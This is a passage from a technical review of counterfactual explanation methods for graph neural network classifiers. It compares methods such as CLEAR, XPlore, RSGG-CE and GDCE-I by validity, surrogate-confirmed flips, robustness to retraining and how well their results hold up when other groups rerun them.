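NAFR equals the flip ratio multiplied by NA. Suppose one explainer flips 10 of 100 graphs and the surrogate confirms all 10, while another flips 90 and the surrogate confirms 60. The first has an NA of 1.00 and an NAFR of 0.10, and the second has an NA of 0.67 and an NAFR of 0.60. In Bechtoldt and Bender's tests, XPlore flipped 92% of the mutagenicity compounds, but the surrogate confirmed only 64% of those flips.

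The gap can be much larger for images. Bender and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise smiles in photographs where a small copyright tag tended to appear with a smile. An existing explainer, DiME, flipped 88.5% of the images, but the surrogate confirmed only 12.4% of the flips. The figures for their own method were 94% and 100%. But that method searches with the gradients of a smoothed copy of the classifier, also made by distillation, so it favours changes that work on more than one network.

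The surrogate stands in for a broader idea of faithfulness. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) sets three conditions: the counterfactual is realistic, inputs very close to it also get the target label, and the change follows the main direction in which the classifier's decision varies. On graphs, the second condition could be tested directly, without a second classifier. A molecule with 24 atoms has 276 neighbours that differ from it by the presence of one bond, and f could label all the legal ones in moments.

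A non-adversarial rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often the surrogate agrees with f on unaltered graphs, which Bechtoldt and Bender do not report. If the two classifiers agree on 91% of real molecules, an NA of 0.91 may be about as good as an explainer can get. The formula also checks the surrogate's label only for the counterfactual, so it would count a flip as confirmed even if the surrogate already gave the original graph the target label. Also requiring f_sur(G) = f(G) would fix this.

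### Stronger guidance, weaker transfer

Bechtoldt and Bender also ran their diffusion method, GDCE-I, on the mutagenicity compounds at three settings of the guidance scale s, which controls how strongly the method steers each graph towards the target label.

| Guidance s | Flip ratio | NA | NAFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.740 | 0.944 | 0.699 |
| 3 | 0.970 | 0.913 | 0.886 |
| 5 | 0.998 | 0.896 | 0.894 |

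Stronger guidance flipped more graphs, but the surrogate confirmed a smaller share of the flips. The share of flipped graphs that were legal molecules also fell, from 85% to 84% and then 78%. Bechtoldt and Bender conclude that stronger guidance pushes graphs away from the real data.

The paper's text and table disagree about the strongest setting. The table has the values shown above, while the text gives 0.879 for both NA and NAFR. The table's figures are more consistent with each other, since 0.998 × 0.896 is 0.894. The discrepancy affects one of the paper's two reasons for choosing s = 3 for the main experiments, that NAFR is highest there. This is true with the text's figure but not with the table's. The other reason still holds, because s = 3 gives the largest share of graphs that both flip and are legal molecules (82%, compared with 63% and 77%).

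NA falls under either version, but only by about as much as the standard deviation across five runs at s = 1, which is 0.054. Part of the drop may also come from the newly flipped molecules, which may be harder to flip convincingly at any setting. Between s = 1 and s = 3, the flip ratio rose by 23 points and the confirmed flips by nearly 19. If the earlier flips stayed as they were, the surrogate confirmed about 81% of the new ones.

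### Is a quirk of the classifier unfaithful?

The surrogate test may measure fidelity to the data rather than to the classifier, because it discards whatever is peculiar to f and keeps what most networks would learn from the same data. Suppose that f, only because of how its weights were initialized, labels any molecule with a certain unusual ring non-mutagenic, and the surrogate doesn't. A counterfactual that adds the ring shows something true about f, but the test classifies it as adversarial.

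Bender and colleagues reply that a search can exploit "spurious local variations" in a classifier's output, which do not represent how it generally behaves. In *Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks* (2021), Bajaj, Chu and colleagues similarly argue that an explanation optimised for one graph easily fits noise in that graph.

RCExplainer looks for rules that many graphs share. It uses the vectors that the classifier computes for whole graphs just before its final layers. With the usual activation functions, flat boundaries divide the space of these vectors into regions, and all graphs in a region get the same label. RCExplainer picks boundaries that enclose many graphs of one class and few of any other. It then trains a small network to select edges so that a graph with only those edges stays inside the region and the graph without them falls outside. The explanation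 is therefore based on boundaries that apply to many graphs, without a second classifier.

Distillation also partly weakens the objection, because the surrogate learns from f's labels, including f's mistakes. If the unusual ring occurs in enough training molecules, the surrogate will probably learn the quirk too and confirm the flip. The test mostly discards behaviour that does not show up in f's labels on real molecules. The objection is stronger against a surrogate trained on the dataset's original labels, which contain no information about f.

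Only f itself can be used to test how general the remaining quirks are. One could add the same ring to 500 other molecules and classify them with f. If 400 of them flip, the ring affects f's predictions in general, whatever the surrogate's output. If only three flip, the reply is right and the counterfactual describes little more than a single graph. This seems a better test of generality than transfer to another network, since adversarial examples often transfer between networks trained on the same data. A low NA is therefore a reason to examine a counterfactual more closely, but not enough to reject it.

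### Counterfactuals that survive retraining

A related aim is for a counterfactual to keep its label when the classifier's owner trains it again. Villia and colleagues name this kind of robustness as a further desirable property of graph counterfactuals. Duell, Jimenez Rodriguez and Albarracin (2026), in *AVCG*, build it into the training of an encoder and decoder that output counterfactuals directly. Their loss resembles CLEAR's, but averages the prediction term over many classifiers:

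L = −E_q E_θ[ log p_θ(y\*|x′) ] + KL( q(z|x, y\*) ‖ p(z) ) + λ·E_q[ d(x, x′) ]

The average over θ can cover random variations of one network, made by switching off some of its weights, or only those variations whose validation error is within a set margin of the lowest.

Duell and colleagues then tested the counterfactuals on five newly trained networks. On breast cancer records, every counterfactual from an earlier method by Schut and colleagues changed the original classifier's label, but the new networks assigned the changed label to only 66% of them on average. On a spam dataset, the share fell from 99% on the original classifier to 77% on the new networks. For AVCG, the new networks assigned the changed label to at least 99.6% of the counterfactuals on all four tabular datasets.

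They also derive a bound on how often a counterfactual keeps its label when the classifier is retrained. If the target label's probability has mean m and variance σ² across the set of classifiers, a new classifier from that set gives it a probability above m − β in at least a fraction 1 − σ²/β² of cases. With m = 0.95, σ² = 0.002 and β = 0.45, the probability stays above 0.5 and the counterfactual keeps its label at least 99% of the time. The guarantee holds only if the retrained classifier belongs to the set, which new training data could prevent.

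Making counterfactuals survive retraining can make them explain less. AVCG's two main results tables omit the distance from the original record. On the income data, AVCG's counterfactuals all lay at nearly the same average distance from the target class (8.3, with a standard deviation of 0.05, compared with 2 to 3.4 for the other methods). Repeated samples for one person also hardly differed. Both results would occur if the generator gave almost everyone the same typical high-income record. Any reasonable classifier would label such a record high-income, but the record would explain little about a particular person's case.

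Even without such a collapse, a counterfactual that works on every plausible classifier describes what those classifiers have in common. This makes it more useful to an applicant who will be judged by next year's version of the model than to someone auditing this year's version.

### Edits that hit a known cause

If we know what determines the label, we can check whether the edits change it. In many mutagenic compounds, the cause is probably a nitro group attached to a benzene ring. Bechtoldt and Bender's classifier labels 94.6% of the 669 molecules with this motif mutagenic. Bechtoldt and Bender ran GDCE-I on the 116 test molecules that contain the motif and have that label, and it flipped the label of 115. Of the 115 counterfactuals, 107 (93.0%) altered the motif and 83 (72.2%) were legal molecules. In one example, GDCE-I moved the nitro group from the ring to another part of the molecule.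 In another, it replaced the nitro group with a sulphur and two oxygens.

Random edits might also reach 93.0%, so the figure may not be strong evidence. Across the general test sample, GDCE-I changed 11% of the atoms and a number of bonds equal to 34% of the original total. For a molecule with about 30 atoms and 31 bonds, that is three atoms and ten or eleven bonds. The motif has nine atoms and nine bonds. If five of the bond changes are deletions and all edits fall at random, at least one edit touches the motif about 95% of the time. The comparison is rough, since these 116 molecules may have needed fewer edits than average. Motif proximity, the share of edits that touch the motif, would be more informative.

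The nitro group is also a known cause of mutagenicity, which is not the same as a known cause of the classifier's output. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022), which introduced CF², counts the motif in the full dataset of 4,337 molecules:

| | With the motif | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Mutagenic | 448 | 1,953 |
| Not mutagenic | 83 | 1,853 |

About 81% of the mutagenic molecules lack the motif, so the test covers a minority of the cases a chemist might ask about. The classifier must be using something else for the rest.

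A second test by Bechtoldt and Bender avoids part of this problem, because the label in their Benzene dataset depends only on whether a molecule contains a benzene ring. The classifier that takes bond types into account is 100% accurate on the test molecules. GDCE-I flipped the classifier's label for 94.8% of the molecules sampled, three quarters of them without adding or deleting a bond, typically by replacing one ring atom with an atom of another element. Only about 29% of the outputs were legal molecules. Of these legal counterfactuals, 86.4% had gained or lost a benzene ring. In the rest, the classifier's label changed to "benzene ring" although the molecule had none.

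A test against the known cause counts those cases as explainer failures, even though they reveal a real error in a classifier with a perfect test score. Scoring against ground truth about the data can therefore penalise a faithful counterfactual, just as scoring against a surrogate can.

Planting a shortcut in the training data gives a more direct test of what the classifier relies on. Bender and colleagues made images of a square on a background. The label depends on the square's brightness, but the background's brightness varies with it and the background covers more pixels, so the classifier learns to use the background. Their "dominant rate" is how often counterfactuals mainly change the background, divided by how often the background dominates the classifier's decision. The rate was 0% for DiME, 37% for ACE, and 104% for their own method. DiME produced valid counterfactuals for 32% of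 the images, flipping the prediction each time, but they hid the classifier's main flaw, which was its reliance on the background.

One could do the same with molecules by attaching a harmless group to most of the mutagenic training examples, confirming that the classifier depends on it, and checking whether the counterfactuals remove it. An autoencoder trained on molecules without the added group might have trouble reproducing it, and that difficulty would directly measure the conflict between the data and the classifier. Bender and colleagues consider a crude counterfactual more valuable than a polished one if only the crude one reveals the features a classifier uses.

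### Undoing the edits

The tests above evaluate a counterfactual as a whole. To find out which edits the classifier responds to, one can undo them and see whether the label changes back. In the grant example, this takes two more classifier calls.

| Collaboration | Culture | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Rejected |
| More | Unchanged | Granted |
| Unchanged | Better | Rejected |
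| More | Better | Granted |

Let Δ be the set of edits that turn the factual graph G into the counterfactual, and let G ⊕ S be G after only the edits in S. An edit e is needed if f(G ⊕ (Δ∖{e})) ≠ y\*, and it is enough by itself if f(G ⊕ {e}) = y\*. In this example, the extra collaboration meets both conditions, while the change in culture meets neither.

Testing each edit separately can mislead when edits duplicate each other. Suppose a classifier labels a molecule mutagenic if it has at least one nitro group, and a counterfactual adds two. Undoing either one leaves the label unchanged, so both appear unnecessary, although undoing both restores the original label. A better procedure undoes edits one at a time, leaves each undone if the label stays flipped, and stops when undoing any single remaining edit would restore the original label. Which edits remain depends on the order of testing,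 but each is needed given the others. For a counterfactual with 51 edits, the average for Hansen and colleagues' guided search on mutagenicity compounds, this takes at most 1,326 calls to the classifier, compared with about 2 × 10¹⁵ for testing every subset.

Some explainers already remove unnecessary edits from their counterfactuals. *Counterfactual Graphs for Explainable Classification of Brain Networks* (2021) describes a search that adds and removes random edges until the label flips, then reverses the changes that the flip doesn't need. Abrate and colleagues also apply this backward search starting from the nearest real brain network of the other class. The resulting counterfactuals were much closer to the original networks than those of the other methods they tested. However, a network partway between two people's brains may resemble neither, so reversing edits can make the counterfactual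 less plausible.

Villia and colleagues turn the idea into a score called minimality, which measures whether smaller subsets of a counterfactual's edits leave the original prediction unchanged. Their random search gets the best score, 1, because it tries the smallest sets of edits first and stops as soon as the prediction changes. A perfect score shows that every edit is needed, but the edits may still rely on a quirk that works on only one graph.

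*Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* formalises both conditions for subgraph explanations. It defines the probability of necessity (PN) as the share of graphs whose label changes when the explanation is removed, and the probability of sufficiency (PS) as the share whose label stays the same when only the explanation is kept. On molecules selected so that the nitro motif determines the label, CF-GNNExplainer had a PN of 96% but a PS of 7%, so the bonds it found were usually necessary for the prediction but rarely sufficient. Gem, which trains an autoencoder to output the explanatory subgraph, had a PN of 83% and a PS of 76%. CF², which optimises both conditions, had a PN of 97% and a PS of 100%. On three datasets with known motifs, explainers that scored well on PN and PS together also tended to recover the motifs.

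Two separate averages can hide a problem, because an explanation may be necessary for some graphs and sufficient for others. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Probability of Necessity and Sufficiency of Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, therefore use the probability that both hold at once (PNS). It is hard to compute exactly, so they maximise a lower bound:

PNS ≥ max( 0, PN + PS − 1 )

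With a PN of 0.9 and a PS of 0.8, the probability that both conditions hold is at least 0.7. With 0.96 and 0.07, the minimum is only 0.03. These measures treat the explanation as a single block. To use them on a counterfactual, one would apply them to single edits or small groups of edits.

For molecules, it makes more sense to undo related edits together, such as all those that add a nitro group. Undoing only one of the group's bonds can leave an atom with an impossible valence, and the classifier's output for such a graph may be a poor guide to how it treats real molecules.

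Edits that fail the test are not necessarily mistakes, since the autoencoder may have made them to keep the graph realistic, as with the team's culture. An explainer could keep these edits and list them separately from the ones needed to change the label. The team leader would then see more collaboration as the reason for the new label and better culture as something that tends to come with it.

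## Do the results hold up when others rerun them, and how do rival methods compare?

Four later papers ran CLEAR as a baseline for their own methods. In the original tests, 94% to 98% of CLEAR's counterfactuals flipped the classifier's decision. In the reruns, the percentage was mostly much lower, and it was zero on some datasets.

Prenkaj and colleagues tested CLEAR alongside GRACIE in 2024. CLEAR's first-ranked counterfactual belonged to the other class for 45.8% of the synthetic trees and cycles, 21.4% of the Bitcoin Alpha networks, 12.5% of the Bitcoin OTC networks, 2.4% of the co-authorship networks and none of the Bonanza networks. On the last two datasets, CLEAR usually found no counterfactual and returned its input.

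CLEAR was at a disadvantage in this test because it learned only from the first snapshot, while GRACIE kept retraining as the data changed. But that can't fully explain CLEAR's low scores, because the averages include the first snapshot. Its score of 0.000 on Bonanza means that it failed on that snapshot too. On the co-authorship networks, even if all its successes came from the first snapshot, its validity on that snapshot was at most about a quarter.

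CLEAR may have done poorly because of how it was trained. Prenkaj and colleagues trained it with preset values for 50 passes through the data, compared with 1,000 in the original tests, but tuned GRACIE for the score they report. They also used each graph's true class in place of a trained classifier's output, which may have left CLEAR without the gradient it needs.

Prado-Romero, Prenkaj and Stilo (2023), in *Robust Stochastic Graph Generator for Counterfactual Explanations*, tuned CLEAR for validity on a dataset of trees and cycles. Tuning halved the number of edits but did not raise validity, which was 50.4% on that dataset and 55.4% on brain networks. Poor tuning is therefore a less likely explanation for this result.

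The figure of 50.4% is also the share of trees in the dataset. A dense graph nearly always contains a cycle, so a generator that returns a dense graph for every input flips all the trees and no other graphs. CLEAR's average of 62 edits to graphs with about 28 edges fits this explanation, and Prenkaj and colleagues explain its score near one half in the same way. CF² apparently deleted every edge, since it flipped 49.6% of the graphs, the share with cycles, and its average of 27.6 edits equals the average number of edges.

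De Sanctis and colleagues ran CLEAR on 18 datasets in 2026. Its validity ranged from 0% to 90%, with a median of about 30%. On 12 of the datasets, it beat a baseline that makes a few random edge changes, but it did worse on the other six. Its validity on trees and cycles was 51%, similar to the results of the other two reruns.

*GCFX* reran CLEAR with the settings from CLEAR's official code and found a different failure. After a selection step, CLEAR's counterfactuals covered only 11% to 24% of the input graphs and had the highest cost on all four datasets. Yet CLEAR came second on the confidence ratio every time. Its counterfactuals evidently got the classifier to predict the target label but were too far from the input graphs to explain many of them.

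### What could explain the gap

The original labels were unusually easy to change gradually. On IMDB-M, for example, the label depended on the average number of connections, so each added or removed edge moved the graph a little closer to the other class. By contrast, whether a graph contains a cycle can depend on a single edge, and a generator has little to guide it until it finds the right one. CLEAR's validity was 96% on IMDB-M with the invented labels and 56% on the IMDB benchmark that De Sanctis and colleagues used. The two tests also differ in their classifiers and possibly in their graphs, so the labels may account for only part of the drop.

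Graph size probably matters as well, because CLEAR has to decode every pair of nodes, from 190 pairs for a Community graph to 72,771 for the largest Bonanza graph, which has 382 nodes. But larger graphs do not always score worse. CLEAR did better on the Bitcoin Alpha networks, which average 82 nodes, than on the co-authorship networks, which average 14.

The four reruns are also not fully independent, because Bardh Prenkaj is an author of three of the papers, which may share code and settings, including any mistakes. All four papers promote a competing method, so their authors had little reason to get the best performance out of CLEAR.

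Still, two separate groups found serious weaknesses in CLEAR, and tuning did not remove them. It therefore seems not to reach its original validity on other data, although the reruns don't show how much of the drop comes from the method itself. Running CLEAR on the original graphs and labels would help separate the causes, but none of the four papers reports such a test.

### Editing the graph with gradients

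XPlore, the method of De Sanctis and colleagues, needs no generator. To avoid the vanishing gradient that stops edge masks from adding edges, it adjusts a copy of the adjacency matrix itself:

P̄ = A + noise at the start, and Â_ij = 1 if σ(P̄_ij) ≥ 0.5

XPlore can raise or lower each entry of P̄, so it can add edges as well as remove them. The threshold would block the gradient, so XPlore uses a straight-through estimator, as VQ-CFX does for its codebook. XPlore also multiplies the node features by a second matrix.

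XPlore's loss includes the prediction term only while the graph has its original label. When the label flips, only the distance term remains, which pulls the graph back towards the original. If the label reverts, the prediction term returns. XPlore repeats this for a fixed number of steps, such as 50, and keeps the closest counterfactual it finds.

Taken literally, the formula starts each missing edge at 0 plus noise. Since σ(0) is 0.5, about half of the edges missing from the original graph appear in the first candidate. For a BBBP molecule of average size, that means about 125 extra bonds. The distance term can remove them later, but starting from such a dense graph could explain both XPlore's high validity and its large edits.

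XPlore had the highest validity, or tied for it, on 17 of the 18 datasets in its own evaluation. Its results changed when Bechtoldt and Bender ran it with other classifiers and preprocessing. Its validity fell from 51% to 14% on tweets represented as networks of words and rose from 65% to 81% on proteins.

### Training a generator against a discriminator

Prado-Romero and colleagues' RSGG-CE also uses a graph autoencoder, with Kipf and Welling's inner-product decoder, but trains it as the generator in a generative adversarial network. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the generator's outputs from real graphs of the target class, while the generator learns to produce graphs that the discriminator classifies as real. RSGG-CE uses the classifier only to check whether the predicted class of each generated graph has flipped, so it can work with a true black box.

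The decoder outputs a change for each pair of nodes, between −1 and 1, which RSGG-CE adds to the adjacency matrix. A change of −0.7 lowers an existing edge from 1 to 0.3, and a change of 0.4 raises a missing edge from 0 to 0.4. RSGG-CE treats the results as probabilities. It first decides at random which existing edges to keep, then goes through the missing edges one at a time, calling the classifier after each. It stops as soon as the predicted class changes, or returns the input graph if the class never changes.

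On tree and cycle graphs, RSGG-CE flipped the classifier's prediction for 88.5% of graphs with 11 edits on average, while CLEAR flipped 50.4% with 62 edits. On brain networks, RSGG-CE flipped 60.3% and CLEAR 55.4%, a difference of about five networks out of 101. RSGG-CE's advantage may come partly from checking candidates as it builds them, rather than from adversarial training. It called the classifier an average of 122 times per tree or cycle graph.

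In the rerun by De Sanctis and colleagues, RSGG-CE was the second-best method overall. It flipped the classifier's prediction for every graph in one image dataset, for 68% of the trees and cycles, and for none of the collaboration networks in COLLAB. An autoencoder trained and decoded differently from CLEAR can thus do much better, but RSGG-CE doesn't work reliably across datasets either.

### Partial noising and guided denoising

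A discrete diffusion model learns to generate graphs by repairing damaged ones. The forward process replaces atom and bond types at random over many small steps, with "no bond" counting as a bond type. Matrices Q¹, Q², … give the probability of each replacement, and their product gives the result of t steps at once:

q(Gᵗ | G) = ( X Q̄_Xᵗ, E Q̄_Eᵗ ), with Q̄ᵗ = Q¹Q²…Qᵗ

Here X holds the atom types and E the bond types. If each step leaves a bond unchanged with probability 0.98, the bond has an 82% chance of staying unchanged through 10 steps and a 36% chance through 50. A neural network learns to predict the original graph from the damaged one. To generate a new graph, the model starts with pure noise and removes a little at each step.

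*Graph Diffusion Counterfactual Explanation* (GDCE) turns this into an explainer by damaging the factual graph for only τ steps, so that much of its structure remains. It then removes the noise while steering towards the target label. During training, the model sometimes sees the label and sometimes doesn't, so it can make both kinds of prediction. Guidance exaggerates the difference between them:

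p_guided = p(no label) + s · [ p(target label) − p(no label) ]

If a bond has a probability of 0.6 without a label and 0.5 with the target label, a guidance scale s of 3 lowers its probability to 0.3.

The graph always has whole atoms and bonds, unlike the soft graphs in the latent search of Hansen and colleagues. Within one step, the model draws each bond independently, as GraphVAE does, but the next step takes the resulting graph as input and can correct a carbon with five bonds.

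The first tests used all planar graphs with eight nodes, and the goal was to produce a planar graph with one edge fewer. With τ = 50, 91% of the outputs were connected and planar. All of these had the right number of edges, and the average edit distance was 1.57. With τ = 1, only 14% were connected and planar, and with τ = 200 the average distance rose to 3.95.

Changing molecules was much harder. The task was to bring logP, a measure of how well a compound dissolves in fat rather than water, into a range typical of drugs.

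| Noise steps τ | Legal molecules | Legal molecules that reach the range | Outputs that are legal and reach the range | Similarity to the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59% | 32% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 50 | 40% | 41% | 16% | 0.44 |
| 100 | 16% | 50% | 8% | 0.28 |

The fourth column is the product of the second and third, and it falls as τ grows. These tests show that diffusion can edit a graph towards a chosen property, but they did not include a trained classifier or a rival explainer.

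### Recording and replaying the noise

Random draws can change parts of a graph unrelated to the label. GDCE-I, the 2026 version by Bechtoldt and Bender, is meant to prevent this by reusing the random numbers. It also trains the diffusion model on the labels that the classifier assigns, so the model learns what graphs of each predicted class look like without the classifier's gradient.

GDCE-I picks each atom and bond by adding random noise to each option's log-probability and taking the largest sum. The noise is the same as in Gumbel-Softmax, but there is no smoothing. The method first corrupts the factual graph step by step and saves every intermediate graph. Then it works backwards under the original label and constructs noise that makes the model choose exactly the saved atoms and bonds. To produce a counterfactual, it reuses this noise under the target label.

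For example, a bond in the saved graph might have a probability of 0.8 under the original label, and GDCE-I might construct noise of 0.72 for "bond" and 0.23 for "no bond". If the target label lowers the bond's probability to 0.5, adding the noise to the log probabilities gives 0.03 for "bond" and −0.46 for "no bond", so the bond stays. Fresh noise would have removed it half the time. With the constructed noise, the bond disappears only if its probability falls below about 0.38.

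GDCE-I starts with a small τ and increases it until the classifier's label flips. Longer replays generally change more of the graph, so stopping at the first flip should limit the edits, although it doesn't guarantee the fewest possible.

Most of GDCE-I's performance seems to come from the guided diffusion model and the search over τ, even though the recorded noise is central to the method. On the mutagenicity compounds, Bechtoldt and Bender compared GDCE-I with a version that drew fresh noise. The version with fresh noise flipped every molecule, compared with 97.0% for GDCE-I, and almost the same share of outputs were both flipped and legal (80.4% and 81.6%). At the same τ, replaying the recorded noise made smaller edits, but it needed a median of 51 steps to reach a flip, compared with 11 for fresh noise, and by then its edits were no longer smaller.

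### The shared benchmark

Bechtoldt and Bender compared GDCE-I with five other explainers on four datasets, using the same classifier for every method on a given dataset. They ran each method on five samples of 100 graphs, except on the smaller protein dataset, where they used all 174 test graphs once. The table shows the share of graphs for which each method flipped the classifier's prediction. The last column gives their score for compliance with chemical rules on the mutagenicity compounds.

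| Method | Mutagenicity | Benzene | Proteins | Tweets | Rule compliance, Mutagenicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CF² | 0.622 | 0.566 | 0.759 | 0.194 | 0.508 |
| C2Explainer | 0.688 | 0.666 | 0.431 | 0.054 | 0.002 |
| XPlore | 0.922 | 0.670 | 0.805 | 0.142 | 0.050 |
| UCExplainer | 0.158 | 0.202 | 0.241 | 0.532 | 0.088 |
| D4Explainer | 0.138 | 0.290 | 0.132 | 0.000 | 0.120 |
| GDCE-I | 0.970 | 0.888 | 0.851 | 0.996 | 0.744 |

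GDCE-I has the highest flip rate on every dataset, but its lead varies. On proteins, it flipped 148 graphs and XPlore flipped 140. On tweets, it flipped nearly every graph but changed half of the words. Most of the other methods, as run here, could not replace one word with another, which severely limits them when the label is a tweet's sentiment. UCExplainer can replace words, and it came second.

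The classifiers for the last two datasets were also weak, with accuracies of 63% on proteins and 65% on tweets. Always guessing the larger class would give about 53% and 52%. Explaining a weak classifier is legitimate, but a high flip rate may then be little evidence of what distinguishes enzymes from other proteins or happy tweets from unhappy ones.

The paper defines rule compliance in two ways, first as the share of counterfactuals that RDKit accepts, and then as the share that RDKit accepts and whose flip the surrogate classifier confirms. The second definition fits the numbers better, because the score never exceeds the share of confirmed flips. On the mutagenicity compounds, the share of confirmed flips was 0.886 for GDCE-I and 0.510 for CF². If the paper used the second definition, RDKit accepted almost all of CF²'s confirmed flips and 84% of GDCE-I's, so GDCE-I scores higher only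 because it flips more molecules. C2Explainer and XPlore have low scores whichever definition was used.

Switching only the classifier changed the other methods' flip rates by up to 0.30 on the mutagenicity compounds. C2Explainer's flip rate fell the most, while UCExplainer's rose. A difference of 0.20 between two papers may therefore reflect their classifiers rather than their explainers.

GDCE-I's flip rate also depends on the classifier. Bechtoldt and Bender report that switching to the shared classifier changed it by at most 0.06. But with a different classifier that also uses bond types, the flip rate fell from 0.970 to 0.770 on the mutagenicity compounds and rose from 0.888 to 0.948 on Benzene.

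### Autoencoders against diffusion

The benchmark does not compare diffusion with the main autoencoder methods, CLEAR and the latent search of Hansen and colleagues, which Bechtoldt and Bender discuss only as related work. It also omits RSGG-CE. Bechtoldt and Bender's criticism of continuous latent spaces may be right, but these results don't test it.

In the 18-dataset evaluation by De Sanctis and colleagues, the autoencoder CLEAR had higher validity than the diffusion method D4Explainer on 11 datasets, the same on four and lower on three. This provides little evidence about GDCE-I, which works quite differently from D4Explainer. D4Explainer is trained to flip labels, but nothing guides it towards a target label when it generates a graph, and it cannot change atom or bond types.

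Even the comparison between CLEAR and D4Explainer is questionable. On several datasets, D4Explainer had exactly the same validity as CF-GNNExplainer, which only deletes edges. This could happen if both methods turned almost every graph into one that the classifier puts in the same class, so that only graphs from the other class counted as flipped.

A later comparison by Villia and colleagues, from September 2026, tests CF², D4Explainer, RSGG-CE and GIST on graph classification. D4Explainer uses diffusion, and RSGG-CE uses a generator built from an autoencoder. The comparison does not include CLEAR, the latent search or GDCE-I.

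GDCE-I has the strongest published results among these methods on molecules, but those results come from its developers, Bechtoldt and Bender, who caution against concluding that generative explainers are better in general. Unlike mask-based explainers, GDCE-I needs a new diffusion model for each dataset. The developers also expect it to have no advantage on synthetic graphs with planted motifs, which have little realistic structure for the model to learn.
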